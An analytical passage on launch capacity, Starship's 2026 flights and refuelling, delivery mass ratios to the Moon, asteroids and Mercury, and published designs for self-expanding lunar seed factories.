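CASC, China's main state-owned rocket company, launched more than half of the 487 tonnes that SpaceX did not carry in 2025. BryceTech puts CASC's upmass at 262 tonnes, up from 165 in 2024. At that rate, Chinese upmass would double every 18 months, but growth looks slower in 2026. China had launched 214.5 tonnes by late September, according to McDowell's table, compared with 338 tons in all of 2025, according to Aviation Week.

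China may gain more from reusing its boosters, the large first stages that lift rockets off the ground. In July 2026 a CASC subsidiary caught the first stage of a Long March 10B in a net at sea. This was China's first recovery of a booster from an orbital rocket, according to the OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026), and Milbank (2026) lists it as the first time anyone had used a net. Only American companies had recovered such boosters before. SpaceX first did so in 2015 and took about another decade to reach 165 launches a year, so one catch does not mean Chinese upmass will rise quickly.

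Blue Origin flew its heavy New Glenn rocket twice in 2025 and landed a booster. A New Glenn exploded in 2026, and by August the company had traced the explosion to an engine problem. Spaceflight Now reported in August, in *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab’s Neutron rocket ‘is narrowing’* (2026), that Rocket Lab's smaller Neutron may not fly before 2027. A large increase in the mass launched worldwide over the next few years therefore depends mostly on Starship.

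### Starship's flights in 2026

Starship consists of a booster and an upper stage. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. In its S-1 filing, SpaceX rates the rocket at 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit when both stages return, as Tunguz notes in an analysis of the filing. A redesigned third version, V3, first flew in May 2026. SpaceX gave it less structural mass than earlier versions so that it could carry more, according to a company briefing covered by SatNews (2026).

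The May flight was suborbital. One of the ship's six engines failed, so the other five burned for about a minute longer. ISS Tracker's *SpaceX launches first Starship V3* reports that the ship then released 20 dummy satellites and two small spacecraft carrying parts for future Starlinks. Scientific American reported that the next ship, on 24 July, also flew a suborbital path and released 20 real Starlink satellites of the new V3 type, but that the landing burn seems to have failed on the booster, which hit the water hard.

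Starship first reached orbit on 28 September and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, but an engine problem led SpaceX to end the planned ten-hour mission early (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). The next flight took off on 13 November with another 26. The ship circled Earth 14 times and returned to Texas after 22.5 hours, where the tower caught it on 14 November, the first catch of a ship returning from orbit. The booster's onboard system detected a fuel-system alarm and sent it to a splashdown offshore instead of back to the tower (Cosmic Log, 2026, *SpaceX catches a Starship from orbit for the first time*).

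Starship's planned full load of V3 satellites gives a way to estimate how much these flights carried. TweakTown's *SpaceX to deploy model next-gen Starlink satellites on its new Starship launch* puts that load at 60 satellites, and Internet in Space's *Starlink V3 Satellites*, a less reliable source, at 60 to 100. If a full load weighs the rated 100 tonnes, each satellite weighs between 1.0 and 1.7 tonnes. The 26 satellites on each orbital flight would then have weighed between 26 and 43 tonnes, about a quarter to two fifths of Starship's rated capacity. The satellites could be somewhat heavier if SpaceX planned the full load for a more powerful version of the rocket.

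That load is modest for a test but large by present standards. SpaceX's average launch in 2025 carried 13.5 tonnes, so each orbital Starship flight carried as much as two or three launches of Falcon 9, the partly reusable rocket that SpaceX has relied on until now. But the year's two orbital flights released only 52 satellites in total, eight fewer than one planned full load.

### The switch from Falcon 9

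SpaceX has begun to retire the Falcon 9 before its successor, Starship, is in regular service. In July 2025, SpaceX vice president Stephanie Bednarek said that Falcon launches would probably peak in 2025 and 2026 and that Starlink would then move to Starship, according to Space4Peace's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*. By September 2026 the wind-down was under way (Russell 2026, *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*). November was the first month since November 2022 in which no Falcon 9 carried Starlink satellites (Wall 2026, *A vision of the future*).

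World upmass could therefore fall before it rises. SpaceX made about ten Starlink launches a month in 2025. At the company's average load, they would have carried about 137 tonnes a month, but the true figure is probably higher because Starlink launches tend to be full. To replace that mass, Starship would have to fly three to five times a month with loads like those of 2026, or between one and two times a month at its rated capacity. It flew once in November. American launches had already slowed by late September, when Jonathan's Space Pages showed 121 orbital attempts for the year, against 181 in all of 2025.

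The dip may not last long. SpaceX planned more than 100 Starship flights a year by 2028, according to *SpaceX at $15.5B/year growing 18% YoY*, by the investor research firm Sacra. At 100 tonnes each, 100 flights would lift 10,000 tonnes, 3.7 times the world's upmass in 2025. SpaceX is preparing a launch site in Florida and planning another in Louisiana. Its near-term plans have tended to slip only modestly. In late 2024 it aimed for 175 to 180 Falcon launches in 2025, then lowered the target to 165 and met it exactly. It expected Starship V3 to fly in March 2026, and the rocket flew in May. But going from two orbital flights a year to a hundred is a much bigger step than meeting either of those targets, and it depends on routinely catching boosters and ships and flying them again soon afterwards.

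### A million tonnes a year, or ten million

In a call with investors on 4 August 2026, Musk predicted that Starship would eventually lift more than a million tons a year, and in the end probably ten million. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* gives no date for either figure.

Launching a million tonnes a year would require a 370-fold increase over BryceTech's 2025 total, or 8.5 doublings. Ten million would require a 3,700-fold increase, or just under 12 doublings. Starting from McDowell's higher total would reduce each count by only about a quarter of a doubling. If upmass kept doubling every 2.2 years, as it did from 2020 to 2025, it would pass a million tonnes a year around 2044 and ten million around 2051. At 2025's slower growth rate, it would reach those levels around 2052 and 2062. To reach a million tonnes a year by 2035, upmass would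 have to double every 14 months. To reach ten million by then, it would have to double every ten months.

The number of flights depends on how much each one carries:

| Payload per flight | Flights a day for 1 million tonnes a year | Flights a day for 10 million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 26 tonnes (low estimate for the 2026 flights) | 105 | 1,050 |
| 43 tonnes (high estimate for the 2026 flights) | 64 | 640 |
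| 100 tonnes (rated capacity) | 27 | 274 |
| 200 tonnes (a hypothetical larger Starship) | 14 | 137 |

At the rated capacity of 100 tonnes per flight, launching a million tonnes a year would take 10,000 flights, or one every 53 minutes. That is about 31 times the 325 orbital launches the world made in 2025, and with a much larger rocket. Ten million tonnes a year would take a launch about every five minutes. Some of those flights would be tankers carrying propellant for other ships.

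The number of rockets this would require depends on how many times each can fly. The most-used Falcon 9 booster has flown 35 times, according to Tunguz. If Starship boosters lasted as long, SpaceX would have to build about 290 a year to launch a million tonnes and nearly 2,900 a year to launch ten million. To reach the higher target while building boosters at the rate of a busy aircraft factory, SpaceX would need each one to last several hundred flights. The ships may wear out sooner than the boosters because they return at orbital speed and need a heat shield. If every mission lasted 22.5 hours, like the November flight, about 26 ships would be in space at any moment for the lower target and 260 for the higher one, with more on the ground between flights.

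These numbers are very large, but they don't conflict with known physics. Airports handle far more departures, and an economy with abundant robot labour could presumably build thousands of boosters. It is harder to assume that the extra capacity would be available for a seed. SpaceX wants it mainly for satellites, and announced projects and regulatory filings already cover more than two million satellites over the next decade. Several filings from 2026 propose computing networks in orbit, one with up to a million satellites. The OECD warns that many such filings are speculative and that the technology is largely unproven at this scale. Still, a million satellites as heavy as the upper estimate for a Starlink V3 would weigh about 1.7 million tonnes, enough to fill every Starship for 20 months at a million tonnes a year.

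## How much of the launched mass reaches a working site

Most of the mass that leaves low Earth orbit for the Moon is propellant, and the spacecraft burns nearly all of it before touchdown. Each tonne in orbit therefore puts only a fraction of a tonne of factory equipment on the surface. That fraction depends on the destination, the engines and how long the trip can take.

### From low Earth orbit to the Moon

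The rocket equation relates a rocket's change of speed to the mass it burns:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in velocity, vₑ is the exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's masses before and after the burn. Rearranging the equation gives the mass ratio, m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ).

Getting from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface takes about 3.1 km/s to set off for the Moon, 0.9 to enter orbit around it and 2.0 to land, or 6.0 km/s in all. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen, the most efficient propellants in common use, give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. For a spacecraft that starts with a mass of 100 tonnes, the sum runs as follows:

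- The mass ratio is e^(6.0/4.4) = 3.91, so 25.6 tonnes reach the surface and the engines burn 74.4.
- If the tanks, engines and legs weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, they take up 7.4 of those 25.6 tonnes.
- That leaves 18.1 tonnes of cargo, or 5.5 tonnes in orbit for every tonne of equipment landed.

Metzger's ratio of four to one is close to what would be possible if the stage itself had no mass. At 5.5 to one, a 12-tonne seed needs 66 tonnes in orbit instead of 48. Dropping an empty stage on the way would lower the ratio to about 4.8. Methane, which Starship burns, has a slower exhaust of about 3.7 km/s and would raise the single-stage ratio to 8.5.

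### Asteroids and Mercury

Reaching the more accessible near-Earth asteroids from low Earth orbit takes a velocity change of about 5 km/s. Their gravity is so weak that a spacecraft hardly has to brake to land, and with the same hydrogen stage, delivering one tonne would take only about four tonnes in orbit. But the trip can take a year or more, during which liquid hydrogen gradually boils away.

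Mercury is much harder to reach, because a spacecraft falling towards the Sun gains speed that it must then lose. Earth circles the Sun at 29.8 km/s and Mercury at 47.9 km/s. On the direct path that needs the least propellant, a spacecraft leaves Earth's neighbourhood travelling 7.5 km/s slower than Earth, falls inward for three and a half months, and arrives 9.6 km/s faster than Mercury. Mercury's gravity raises this difference to 10.5 km/s at the surface.

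Mercury has practically no atmosphere, so a spacecraft landing there must do all its braking with its engines, whereas one returning to Earth can lose most of its speed by air friction. Including the 5.5 km/s needed to leave low Earth orbit, the total velocity change is about 16 km/s.

A single hydrogen-fuelled stage cannot land any cargo. If it started with 100 tonnes in orbit, only 2.6 tonnes could remain after the burns, but the empty stage alone would weigh 9.7 tonnes. Four stages, each dropped when empty, could land about 1.4 tonnes, or one tonne for every 72 in orbit.

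Flying past planets changes a spacecraft's speed without using propellant. NASA's MESSENGER probe used six flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury, and took six and a half years to enter orbit around Mercury in 2011. A Mercury lander on a similar route would still need its engines to provide roughly 10 km/s of velocity change from low Earth orbit. With two hydrogen stages, it would take about 16 tonnes in low Earth orbit to land one tonne, if the hydrogen could be kept cold throughout the trip. The figure would be nearer 28 tonnes if all the burns after departure used propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures, which have an exhaust speed of about 3.1 km/s.

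### Electric propulsion

An ion engine uses electricity to throw out gas at around 30 km/s, about seven times the speed of a hydrogen rocket's exhaust, so it needs far less propellant. But its thrust is tiny, so the spacecraft has to spiral outward for months, and getting from low Earth orbit to lunar orbit takes a delta-v of about 8 km/s instead of 4. An ion engine is also much too weak to land a spacecraft on the Moon or Mercury, so the landing still needs a chemical rocket.

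Suppose a 10-tonne electric tug with 500 kilowatts of power, far more than any electric spacecraft has had so far, leaves low Earth orbit with a total mass of 100 tonnes. If its engines turn 60% of the electricity into thrust, it reaches lunar orbit in about 13 months. After a hydrogen-fuelled landing, the ratio of launched mass to delivered mass is 2.5 to one. The same tug could reach a near-Earth asteroid in about 16 months, at a ratio of 1.6 to one. Mercury would take about three years, and the ratio would be 12 to one with storable propellant for the landing. The stronger sunlight near Mercury might shorten that trip somewhat.

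The tug's longer trip matters because industry that arrives earlier has more time to double. For the same mass in orbit, the tug delivers 2.2 times as much to the Moon as the chemical rocket, but its cargo starts work about 13 months later. If industry on the Moon doubles every year, the two methods lead to about the same amount of industry. The chemical rocket is better if growth is faster than that, and the tug is better if it is slower. For Mercury, the break-even doubling time is also about a year, since the tug delivers six times as much as the direct chemical flight but arrives more than two and a half years later.

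### Refuelling Starship

Starship can carry its rated 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit, but it arrives with nearly empty tanks and needs propellant from tanker Starships to go further. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) describes SpaceX's plan to launch a depot ship, send a tanker to it every week or so, and then refuel the lander from the depot before it leaves for the Moon.

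Estimates of the number of tanker flights needed to send astronauts to the Moon have mostly risen. SpaceX vice president Jessica Jensen said "10-ish" in 2024, while NASA officials have said the high teens, according to The Space Review. Starlust's *NASA’s 2025 Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel report reveals critical 'risks'* says the panel reported a SpaceX proposal for at least twelve. NASA's inspector general estimated 10 to 20 in March 2026 and at least 15 in June, the second figure reported in Gizmodo's *NASA’s Moon Plan Depends on 15 Starship Launches. There’s Just One Problem*. By November, *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space* (Werner, 2026) reported 22. A less reliable source, the blog post *Direct Lunar Ascent Returns* (2025), mentions industry analyses as high as 40.

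Much of this disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how much propellant each tanker delivers and how much boils away. The same blog post puts the lunar Starship's propellant load at about 1,500 tonnes. Filling it would take 15 tanker flights at 100 tonnes each, or 22 at 68 tonnes each.

SpaceX has not said publicly how it will limit boil-off. If a depot received 100 tonnes every eight days and lost an assumed 0.5% of its contents a day, filling it to 1,500 tonnes would take about 22 flights. Sending a tanker every four days would cut that to about 18, saving propellant as well as time. Dinner (2026) reports in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* that SpaceX also plans to refuel in two separate orbits, and calls the number of flights unknown.

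A seed could need fewer tankers than the crewed lander, because machinery does not have to return. If a cargo Starship weighed 120 tonnes empty and landed 100 tonnes of equipment, it would need about 890 tonnes of propellant, or nine full tankers. Ten launches, each able to lift 100 tonnes, would therefore put 100 tonnes on the Moon, a ratio of ten to one. If the cargo ship needed 22 tankers like the crewed lander, the ratio would be 23 to one. Starship has a higher ratio than the hydrogen stage because its exhaust is slower and it lands a very large ship along with the cargo.

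SpaceX plans up to 44 Starship launches a year from its pad at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to Gizmodo. If each lander needs 15 tanker flights, that pad could support fewer than three landings a year. NASA officials estimate that Kennedy's ageing infrastructure also needs at least $1 billion of work, according to *NASA IG Cites Dire NASA Launch Infrastructure Needs* (2026).

No one has yet tested the crucial step, which is transferring methane and oxygen between two ships in orbit. Spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants in orbit since 1978, but methane and oxygen must be kept extremely cold to stay liquid. *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (Space Daily, 2026) reports that Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but that SpaceX had not attempted a transfer between two ships by August 2026. *Starship Flight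 15* (David, 2026) lists no propellant transfer among the main aims of the November flight.

The demonstration had slipped from March 2025 to March 2026, according to New Space Economy, and Profeta's *SpaceX pode precisar de 22 lançamentos para abastecer a Starship em órbita* now gives 2027 for the first test. Even a successful uncrewed landing would leave part of the system unproven, because the test landers will be lighter and need fewer tankers (*NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*). In October 2026 the safety panel urged NASA to review the whole plan because of its refuelling demands, according to SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026). SpaceX may well solve the refuelling problem, as it has solved others that looked as hard, but for now every ratio that depends on tankers is a projection.

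### Deliveries so far and NASA's Moon Base

Each of the six Apollo lunar modules weighed seven or eight tonnes at touchdown, and most of that was the vehicle itself. Recent commercial landers are far smaller. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed in March 2025 with ten NASA instruments weighing about 94 kg in total. NASA's original contract for the delivery was $93 million, or about $1 million per kilogram of instruments.

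Blue Ghost was also the only one of NASA's first four commercial missions to land upright. Of the other three, one never reached the Moon and two toppled over. Delivered mass includes only equipment that works, so every ratio of launched to delivered mass rises by a third if a quarter of landers fail and quadruples if three quarters fail.

NASA wants a permanent outpost near the lunar south pole, called Moon Base. According to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026), robots will look for good sites first, NASA plans to build up power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, and after 2032 it will concentrate on making the outpost livable. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) describes the goal more simply, as a base for astronauts by 2032.

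The next deliveries are small. In June 2026 NASA chose three companies to make four lunar landings (Kovac, 2026, *NASA unveils four new missions*). The contracts total $590 million and are for missions in 2028, according to *NASA Awards $590 Million in Commercial Lunar Payload Services Contracts* (SatNews, 2026). At Blue Ghost's price of about $1 million per kg, that would pay for about 590 kg of payload across all four landings.

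In November NASA selected eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion of lunar deliveries over the next decade. It also awarded $1.3 billion for related work such as communications and drones to survey the surface. The plans include a nuclear-powered rover that would look for ice in permanently dark areas and a tower with solar arrays, batteries and equipment for sending power wirelessly, according to Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026).

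NASA can spend up to $10 billion but has not committed to spending that much. At Blue Ghost's price, the full amount would deliver about 10 tonnes of payload, slightly less than the smallest seed. Larger landers should be considerably cheaper per kilogram, and a working cargo Starship could land about 100 tonnes in one flight. But most of the first cargo will be scientific instruments and equipment for an outpost's basic services, and NASA does not plan to deliver a factory that copies itself.

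### When lunar propellant reduces the launched mass

If the Moon's polar ice can be mined, some of the propellant need not come from Earth, because electricity can split water into hydrogen and oxygen, the propellants in the worked example. A conventional rocket launched from Earth can deliver about 2% of its starting mass to a transfer orbit on the way to geostationary orbit, where many communications satellites sit. One launched from the Moon could deliver about 48%. In *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, Metzger (2023) asks whether mining on the Moon would cancel out this 24-fold advantage.

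Metzger defines the "gear ratio" of a trip as the mass at the start divided by the mass delivered. In the worked example, the gear ratio from low Earth orbit to the Moon is 5.5. The "gear ratio on cost", G, is the gear ratio multiplied by the cost of launching a kilogram of mining equipment and divided by the cost of launching a kilogram of propellant. If both travel on the same rocket, G equals the gear ratio. If the equipment needs a rocket that costs three times as much per kilogram, a gear ratio of 5.5 gives a G of 16.5.

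The other quantity that matters most is the production mass ratio, φ, which is the mass of propellant that the equipment makes in its lifetime divided by the equipment's own mass. Lunar propellant is cheaper than propellant from Earth when

[(x + G)/φ + ω + ξ] × Γ < 1

where x, ω and ξ are the costs of equipment, operations and finance relative to the cost of launch. Γ is the gear ratio from the Moon to the customer divided by the gear ratio from low Earth orbit to the customer.

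Lunar propellant reduces the launched mass, regardless of its cost, when φ > G × Γ. This is the earlier condition with x, ω and ξ set to zero and the ordinary gear ratio used for G. For a customer on the lunar surface, Γ is 1/5.5, so the equipment only has to make more than its own mass in propellant. For a customer in low Earth orbit, Γ is about 5.5, so the equipment has to make about 30 times its own mass, before allowing for the tanker's trip back to the Moon.

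For a seed, the best use of lunar propellant may be landing the cargo. If rockets from Earth carry equipment only as far as lunar orbit, and a reusable lander fuelled on the Moon collects it there, the mass needed in low Earth orbit falls from 5.5 tonnes to 2.9 tonnes per tonne landed. If the lander's empty mass is a quarter of its cargo's mass, each tonne of cargo takes about 1.3 tonnes of lunar propellant. A propellant plant would then save as much launched mass as its own delivery required once it had made a little under three times its own mass in propellant.

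Metzger expects mining equipment to produce about 100 times its own mass. At that rate, about 13,000 tonnes of this equipment could support the landing of a million tonnes of cargo and reduce the mass needed in low Earth orbit by about 2.6 million tonnes. For a 12-tonne seed, the reduction would be only about 31 tonnes, which would hardly justify building a mine and a reusable lander first.

Earlier studies disagreed about the economics. Jones and colleagues found lunar propellant 97% more expensive than propellant from Earth. Bennett and colleagues reworked that study with larger equipment and found costs well below the market price Jones and colleagues had assumed. Metzger attributes some of the negative results to transport plans with a high G and equipment with too low a φ. Heating icy ground under a tent and trapping the vapour beats the threshold by a factor of about ten, even in low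 Earth orbit, while strip mining is closer to the threshold.

Cheaper launches from Earth make it harder for lunar materials to compete with those sent from Earth, but they also lower the cost of sending mining equipment to the Moon and replacing it when it breaks. For a nuclear-powered strip mine, Metzger estimates that replacing whole machines would require spares equal to 28% of the equipment's mass each year. If robots could instead swap modules, which for most machines would weigh a tenth as much as the whole machine, the figure would fall to about 4%.

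The comparison assumes that mining systems will perform as their designers describe, though most are at an early stage, and that the ice is there in a usable form. NASA's polar rover should help to settle whether usable ice is there. Until then, it is safer to assume that all the propellant for the first seed comes from Earth.

### Ratios for later use

The table gives the mass needed in low Earth orbit, including propellant and stages, for each tonne of equipment delivered. The Starship row counts each launch as 100 tonnes. None of the ratios allows for failures. The lunar propellant row leaves out the mass of the plant and the lander.

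| Route | Delta-v from low Earth orbit (km/s) | Travel time | Tonnes in orbit per tonne delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, single hydrogen stage | 6 | days | 5.5 |
| Moon, Starship with 9 to 22 tankers | 6 | days, after months of refuelling | 10–23 |
| Moon, electric tug and chemical landing | 10 | 13 months | 2.5 |
| Moon, landing on lunar propellant | 4 to lunar orbit | days | 2.9 |
| Near-Earth asteroid, hydrogen stage | 5 | about a year | 4 |
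| Near-Earth asteroid, electric tug | 10 | 16 months | 1.6 |
| Mercury, direct, four hydrogen stages | 16 | 3.5 months | 72 |
| Mercury, planetary flybys | 10 | 6.5 years | 16–28 |
| Mercury, electric tug and chemical landing | 32 | 3 years | 12 |

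## Seed factory designs, from 100 tonnes to 12

The mass that must be delivered depends on what the first factory contains. Few engineers have published a list of its machines, and their totals range from about 100 tonnes down to about eight. Better technology explains only part of the decrease, because the designers also expected the first machines to do different jobs and left different items out of their totals.

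### The 100-tonne lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought engineers and academics to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study automation in space. One team designed a robotic lunar factory that would copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the full design, and Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a shorter account.

The seed would land at a site already mapped from orbit and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would first put up a small temporary solar array and three radio beacons for navigation. They would then level the ground and start using mirrors to melt soil into basalt slabs for a floor. The main computer would move to the middle of the floor, and the robots would raise a canopy of solar cells three or four metres above it. The production machinery would go underneath, starting with the chemical plants.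 Setting up would take one working year.

Two mining robots would then fetch soil from a ring-shaped pit up to 20 km away. The chemical plants would sort the minerals with an electric field and treat them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals, silicon and oxygen. Other machines would cast parts from iron, aluminium, magnesium and basalt, trim them with lasers and make electronics. Robots would assemble the parts either into new machines at the edge of the disc, so that the factory grew outward, or into complete copies of the factory for other sites.

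| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical plants | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Fabrication machinery | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Beacons, warehouse and transport vehicles | 3 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The 100 tonnes is a round number inside that range. The team chose it partly because it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered. That comparison is generous, since four Apollo lunar modules together weighed only about 30 tonnes at touchdown. The team could also refer to earlier estimates of 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe and 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves.

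A better reason for not making the seed much lighter is that some equipment doesn't scale down well. Below about one tonne, an acid plant's mass no longer falls in proportion to its output, and the seed's two acid plants already weigh only 1.25 tonnes each.

The lower total of 63 tonnes also seems to leave out the chip plant. Freitas and Gilbreath list electronics manufacturing at three tonnes, in brackets, but their lower estimate for all the fabrication machinery is only 137 kg. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, put the chip plant at seven tonnes, citing an appendix to the same study. Including the chip plant would raise the minimum to 66 to 70 tonnes.

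The total also excludes the floor, because the robots make it on site. A floor three centimetres thick would weigh about 900 tonnes, nine times as much as the seed, and every copy of the factory would need its own. Five paving robots, each laying about six one-metre slabs a day, would take a year to finish one floor.

The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts, although the estimates run from 0.47 to 11.5. It would make 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, a rate the team picked for much the same reasons as it picked the mass. In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory at most lunar sites would stand idle through the night. Since the factory would spend its first working year unpacking, there would be two factories after four calendar years and 512 after 20.

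Growth would be faster if finished machines helped with the next copy instead of each factory building only its own. One factory takes a year to make a copy, two working together take half a year, three take a third, and so on. The working years needed to reach N factories, including the first year for setting up, are then

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N this sum is close to ln N + 0.58, so the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each working year instead of doubling. After ten working years there would be 12,367 factories, which could make about 1.2 million tonnes a year. Freitas and Gilbreath describe this as ten years' growth and say that after 18 years the output would roughly equal that of all human industry. In their table, those dates are 20 and 36 calendar years after landing.

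### How much the 1980 factory could make for itself

Accounts differ on whether this factory was meant to achieve full closure. Metzger and colleagues write that the 1980 strategy did not attempt it. Freitas and Merkle write that the team aimed at 100% closure for materials, parts and energy, but not for information, because people on Earth could have helped to control the machines.

The original text supports Freitas and Merkle's account of the aim. The team listed the elements the factory needed, dropped the exotic ones from the design, and checked that every processing chemical could come from lunar soil. It ended with 18 elements and concluded that they could probably give "virtually 100%" closure of materials. The list included the chemicals for making chips.

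The 80% closure used for this factory in the earlier arithmetic is therefore lower than its designers, Freitas and Zachary, intended. They suggest that it may be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95% and import the rest, which they call "vitamins". Each 100-tonne copy would then need five to ten tonnes from Earth instead of 20, and ten doublings would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes of imports instead of more than 20,000.

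The case for settling for less than full closure comes from a calculation about digging. The extraction ratio, R, is the mass of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element it is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the process recovers. Soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 104 parts per million of carbon. If a machine is 0.1% carbon and the plant recovers 93% of what is there, R is about ten. The same soil can yield all the other elements as well, so the one that is hardest to get sets the ratio for the whole factory.

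The 18-element factory reaches full closure at a ratio of 45 kg of soil per kilogram. A factory built from the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg. But each version passes 90% closure at a ratio between 2 and 14, so most of the digging is for the last 10%. Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that processing all 84 elements would lengthen replication from one year to between 100 and 1,000 years.

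Even the elements on the short list would be in tight supply. The team planned on 4,000 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy, a ratio of 40. That much soil contains only about 200 kg of hydrogen, 80 kg of chlorine and 4 kg of boron, and the team singled out hydrogen as crucial. A site near the poles might now solve the hydrogen shortage, since Metzger and colleagues point to large amounts of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen in the ice there.

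Having the right elements is far from being able to make every part. A rigorous test would trace each element through every machine and process in the factory, which Freitas and Gilbreath considered too much work for one summer. They also call their mass figures "only crude estimates". Freitas and Zachary admit that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and 100 tonnes could be well below it.

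### Starting with machines that cannot copy themselves

Metzger and colleagues avoid the question of minimum size by designing a seed that doesn't have to copy itself. They compare their succession of machines to starting on the Moon with the technology of the 1700s and working forward to the present in a few decades, with Earth supplying the knowledge and the parts that are hard to make. Although the model is dated 2016, the journal version, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization*, appeared in April 2012.

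The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes. A power station accounts for two tonnes and eight 3D printers for another two. The rest is a metal refinery of about one tonne, two chemical plants of 763 kg each, five small excavators, a machine for making solar cells, and three humanoid robots. Electronics make up only about 390 kg of the total, or 5%.

| Generation | What it can make | What it still needs from Earth | Control |
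|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines | People on Earth or at a lunar outpost |
| 2.0 | The same, in larger amounts | Boxed electronics | People on Earth |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals, crude electronic components | Boxed electronics | People on Earth |
| 3.0 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, circuit boards | Chips, within 10% of its electronics | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy |
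| 4.0 | Layered materials, large machines, equipment for making chips | 5% of its electronics | Robots under close supervision |
| 5.0 | Chips, robots, spacecraft | 1% of its electronics | Robots under loose supervision |
| 6.0 | Everything it needs | Nothing | Robots, almost alone |

Parts made from poor alloys have to be thicker to be strong enough, so in the model the machines of generations 2.0 and 2.5 are two and a half times as heavy as the originals. Those of generation 3.0 are one and a half times as heavy as the originals, and later machines weigh the same as the originals.

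The growth rate depends on how fast the printers work. If each of the eight printers makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and has power 70% of the time, together they produce about 24.5 tonnes a year. A crude copy of the first set would weigh about 18 tonnes without its electronics, so the printers would take roughly nine months to make one. This agrees with the modellers' remark that each set makes at most two new ones a year.

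People on Earth would steer the early robots, even though signals take about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back. The operator would control a simulated robot that responds at once, and the real one would copy it as closely as it could. The number of operators would have to grow with the number of robots, which is one reason the plan is to make the robots more autonomous over time.

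Metzger and colleagues report two main results. If the industry manufactures as fast as it can, it needs a total of 41 tonnes landed from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. If it pauses for half the time, it needs 12 tonnes from Earth over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

Both cases begin with the same 7.7 tonnes. The fast case later adds 33 tonnes and the slow case four, because a growing industry needs electronics and robots that it cannot yet make. The slow case needs only 12 tonnes in total because it holds the industry near 100 tonnes until it no longer needs imports, and only then lets it multiply. Sending 29 tonnes more produces a large industry about eight years sooner, which seems worthwhile unless rockets are extremely scarce.

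The same model includes a heavier seed, which the lunar industry sends to the asteroid belt once it can build spacecraft. Six spacecraft carry a total of 72 tonnes of machinery and robots, six times what Earth lands on the Moon in the slow case. The belt is too far away for regular help from Earth.

### What the 12 tonnes depends on

The launch mass depends heavily on how fast the robots work, even if lunar industry starts making its own electronics on schedule. The standard case assumes that one robot takes four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generations and eight weeks by the last. With robots three times faster, even the industry that never pauses needs only about 12 tonnes from Earth. With robots three times slower, it needs 83 tonnes because many more robots have to be launched at the start. Keeping the launch mass down with the slower robots would add six to eight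 years to the whole process.

Sunlight affects the result nearly as much. On a few high points near the poles, panels that follow the Sun might power the industry 70% of the time, compared with 40% closer to the equator. Going from 70% to 40% reduces growth over the whole period by more than a factor of ten, because each generation makes less equipment for the next to work with.

The printers were the weakest part of the plan when the modellers wrote it. Commercial machines then printed only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. At that speed, one generation could take ten years to produce the next, and many machines would have failed by then. Sending more printers helps less and less, because each one must also be copied. Even a factory consisting only of printers would take as long to reproduce itself as one printer, working at its average rate, takes to print its own mass.

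Metzger and colleagues put this minimum at about three months for a 300 kg printer making 0.1 kg an hour. Their own figures imply nearly six, because the printer runs only 70% of the time and would need about 4,300 hours. Copying the printer in crude alloy would take almost 15 months. They conclude that printing must become at least four times faster, and suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in aluminium or iron. Casting is old and quick, so their target of 1 kg an hour doesn't seem unreasonable.

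Other assumptions are harder to check. Metzger and colleagues treat later generations as multiples of the first set, adjusted for weight, without designing their machines. The shares of electronics that the Moon can make are targets they chose. If the industry missed these targets, they would slow its growth to keep launches affordable. That is sensible, but it means the model cannot be used to estimate how likely full closure is. They also leave out the cost of operating the robots from Earth.

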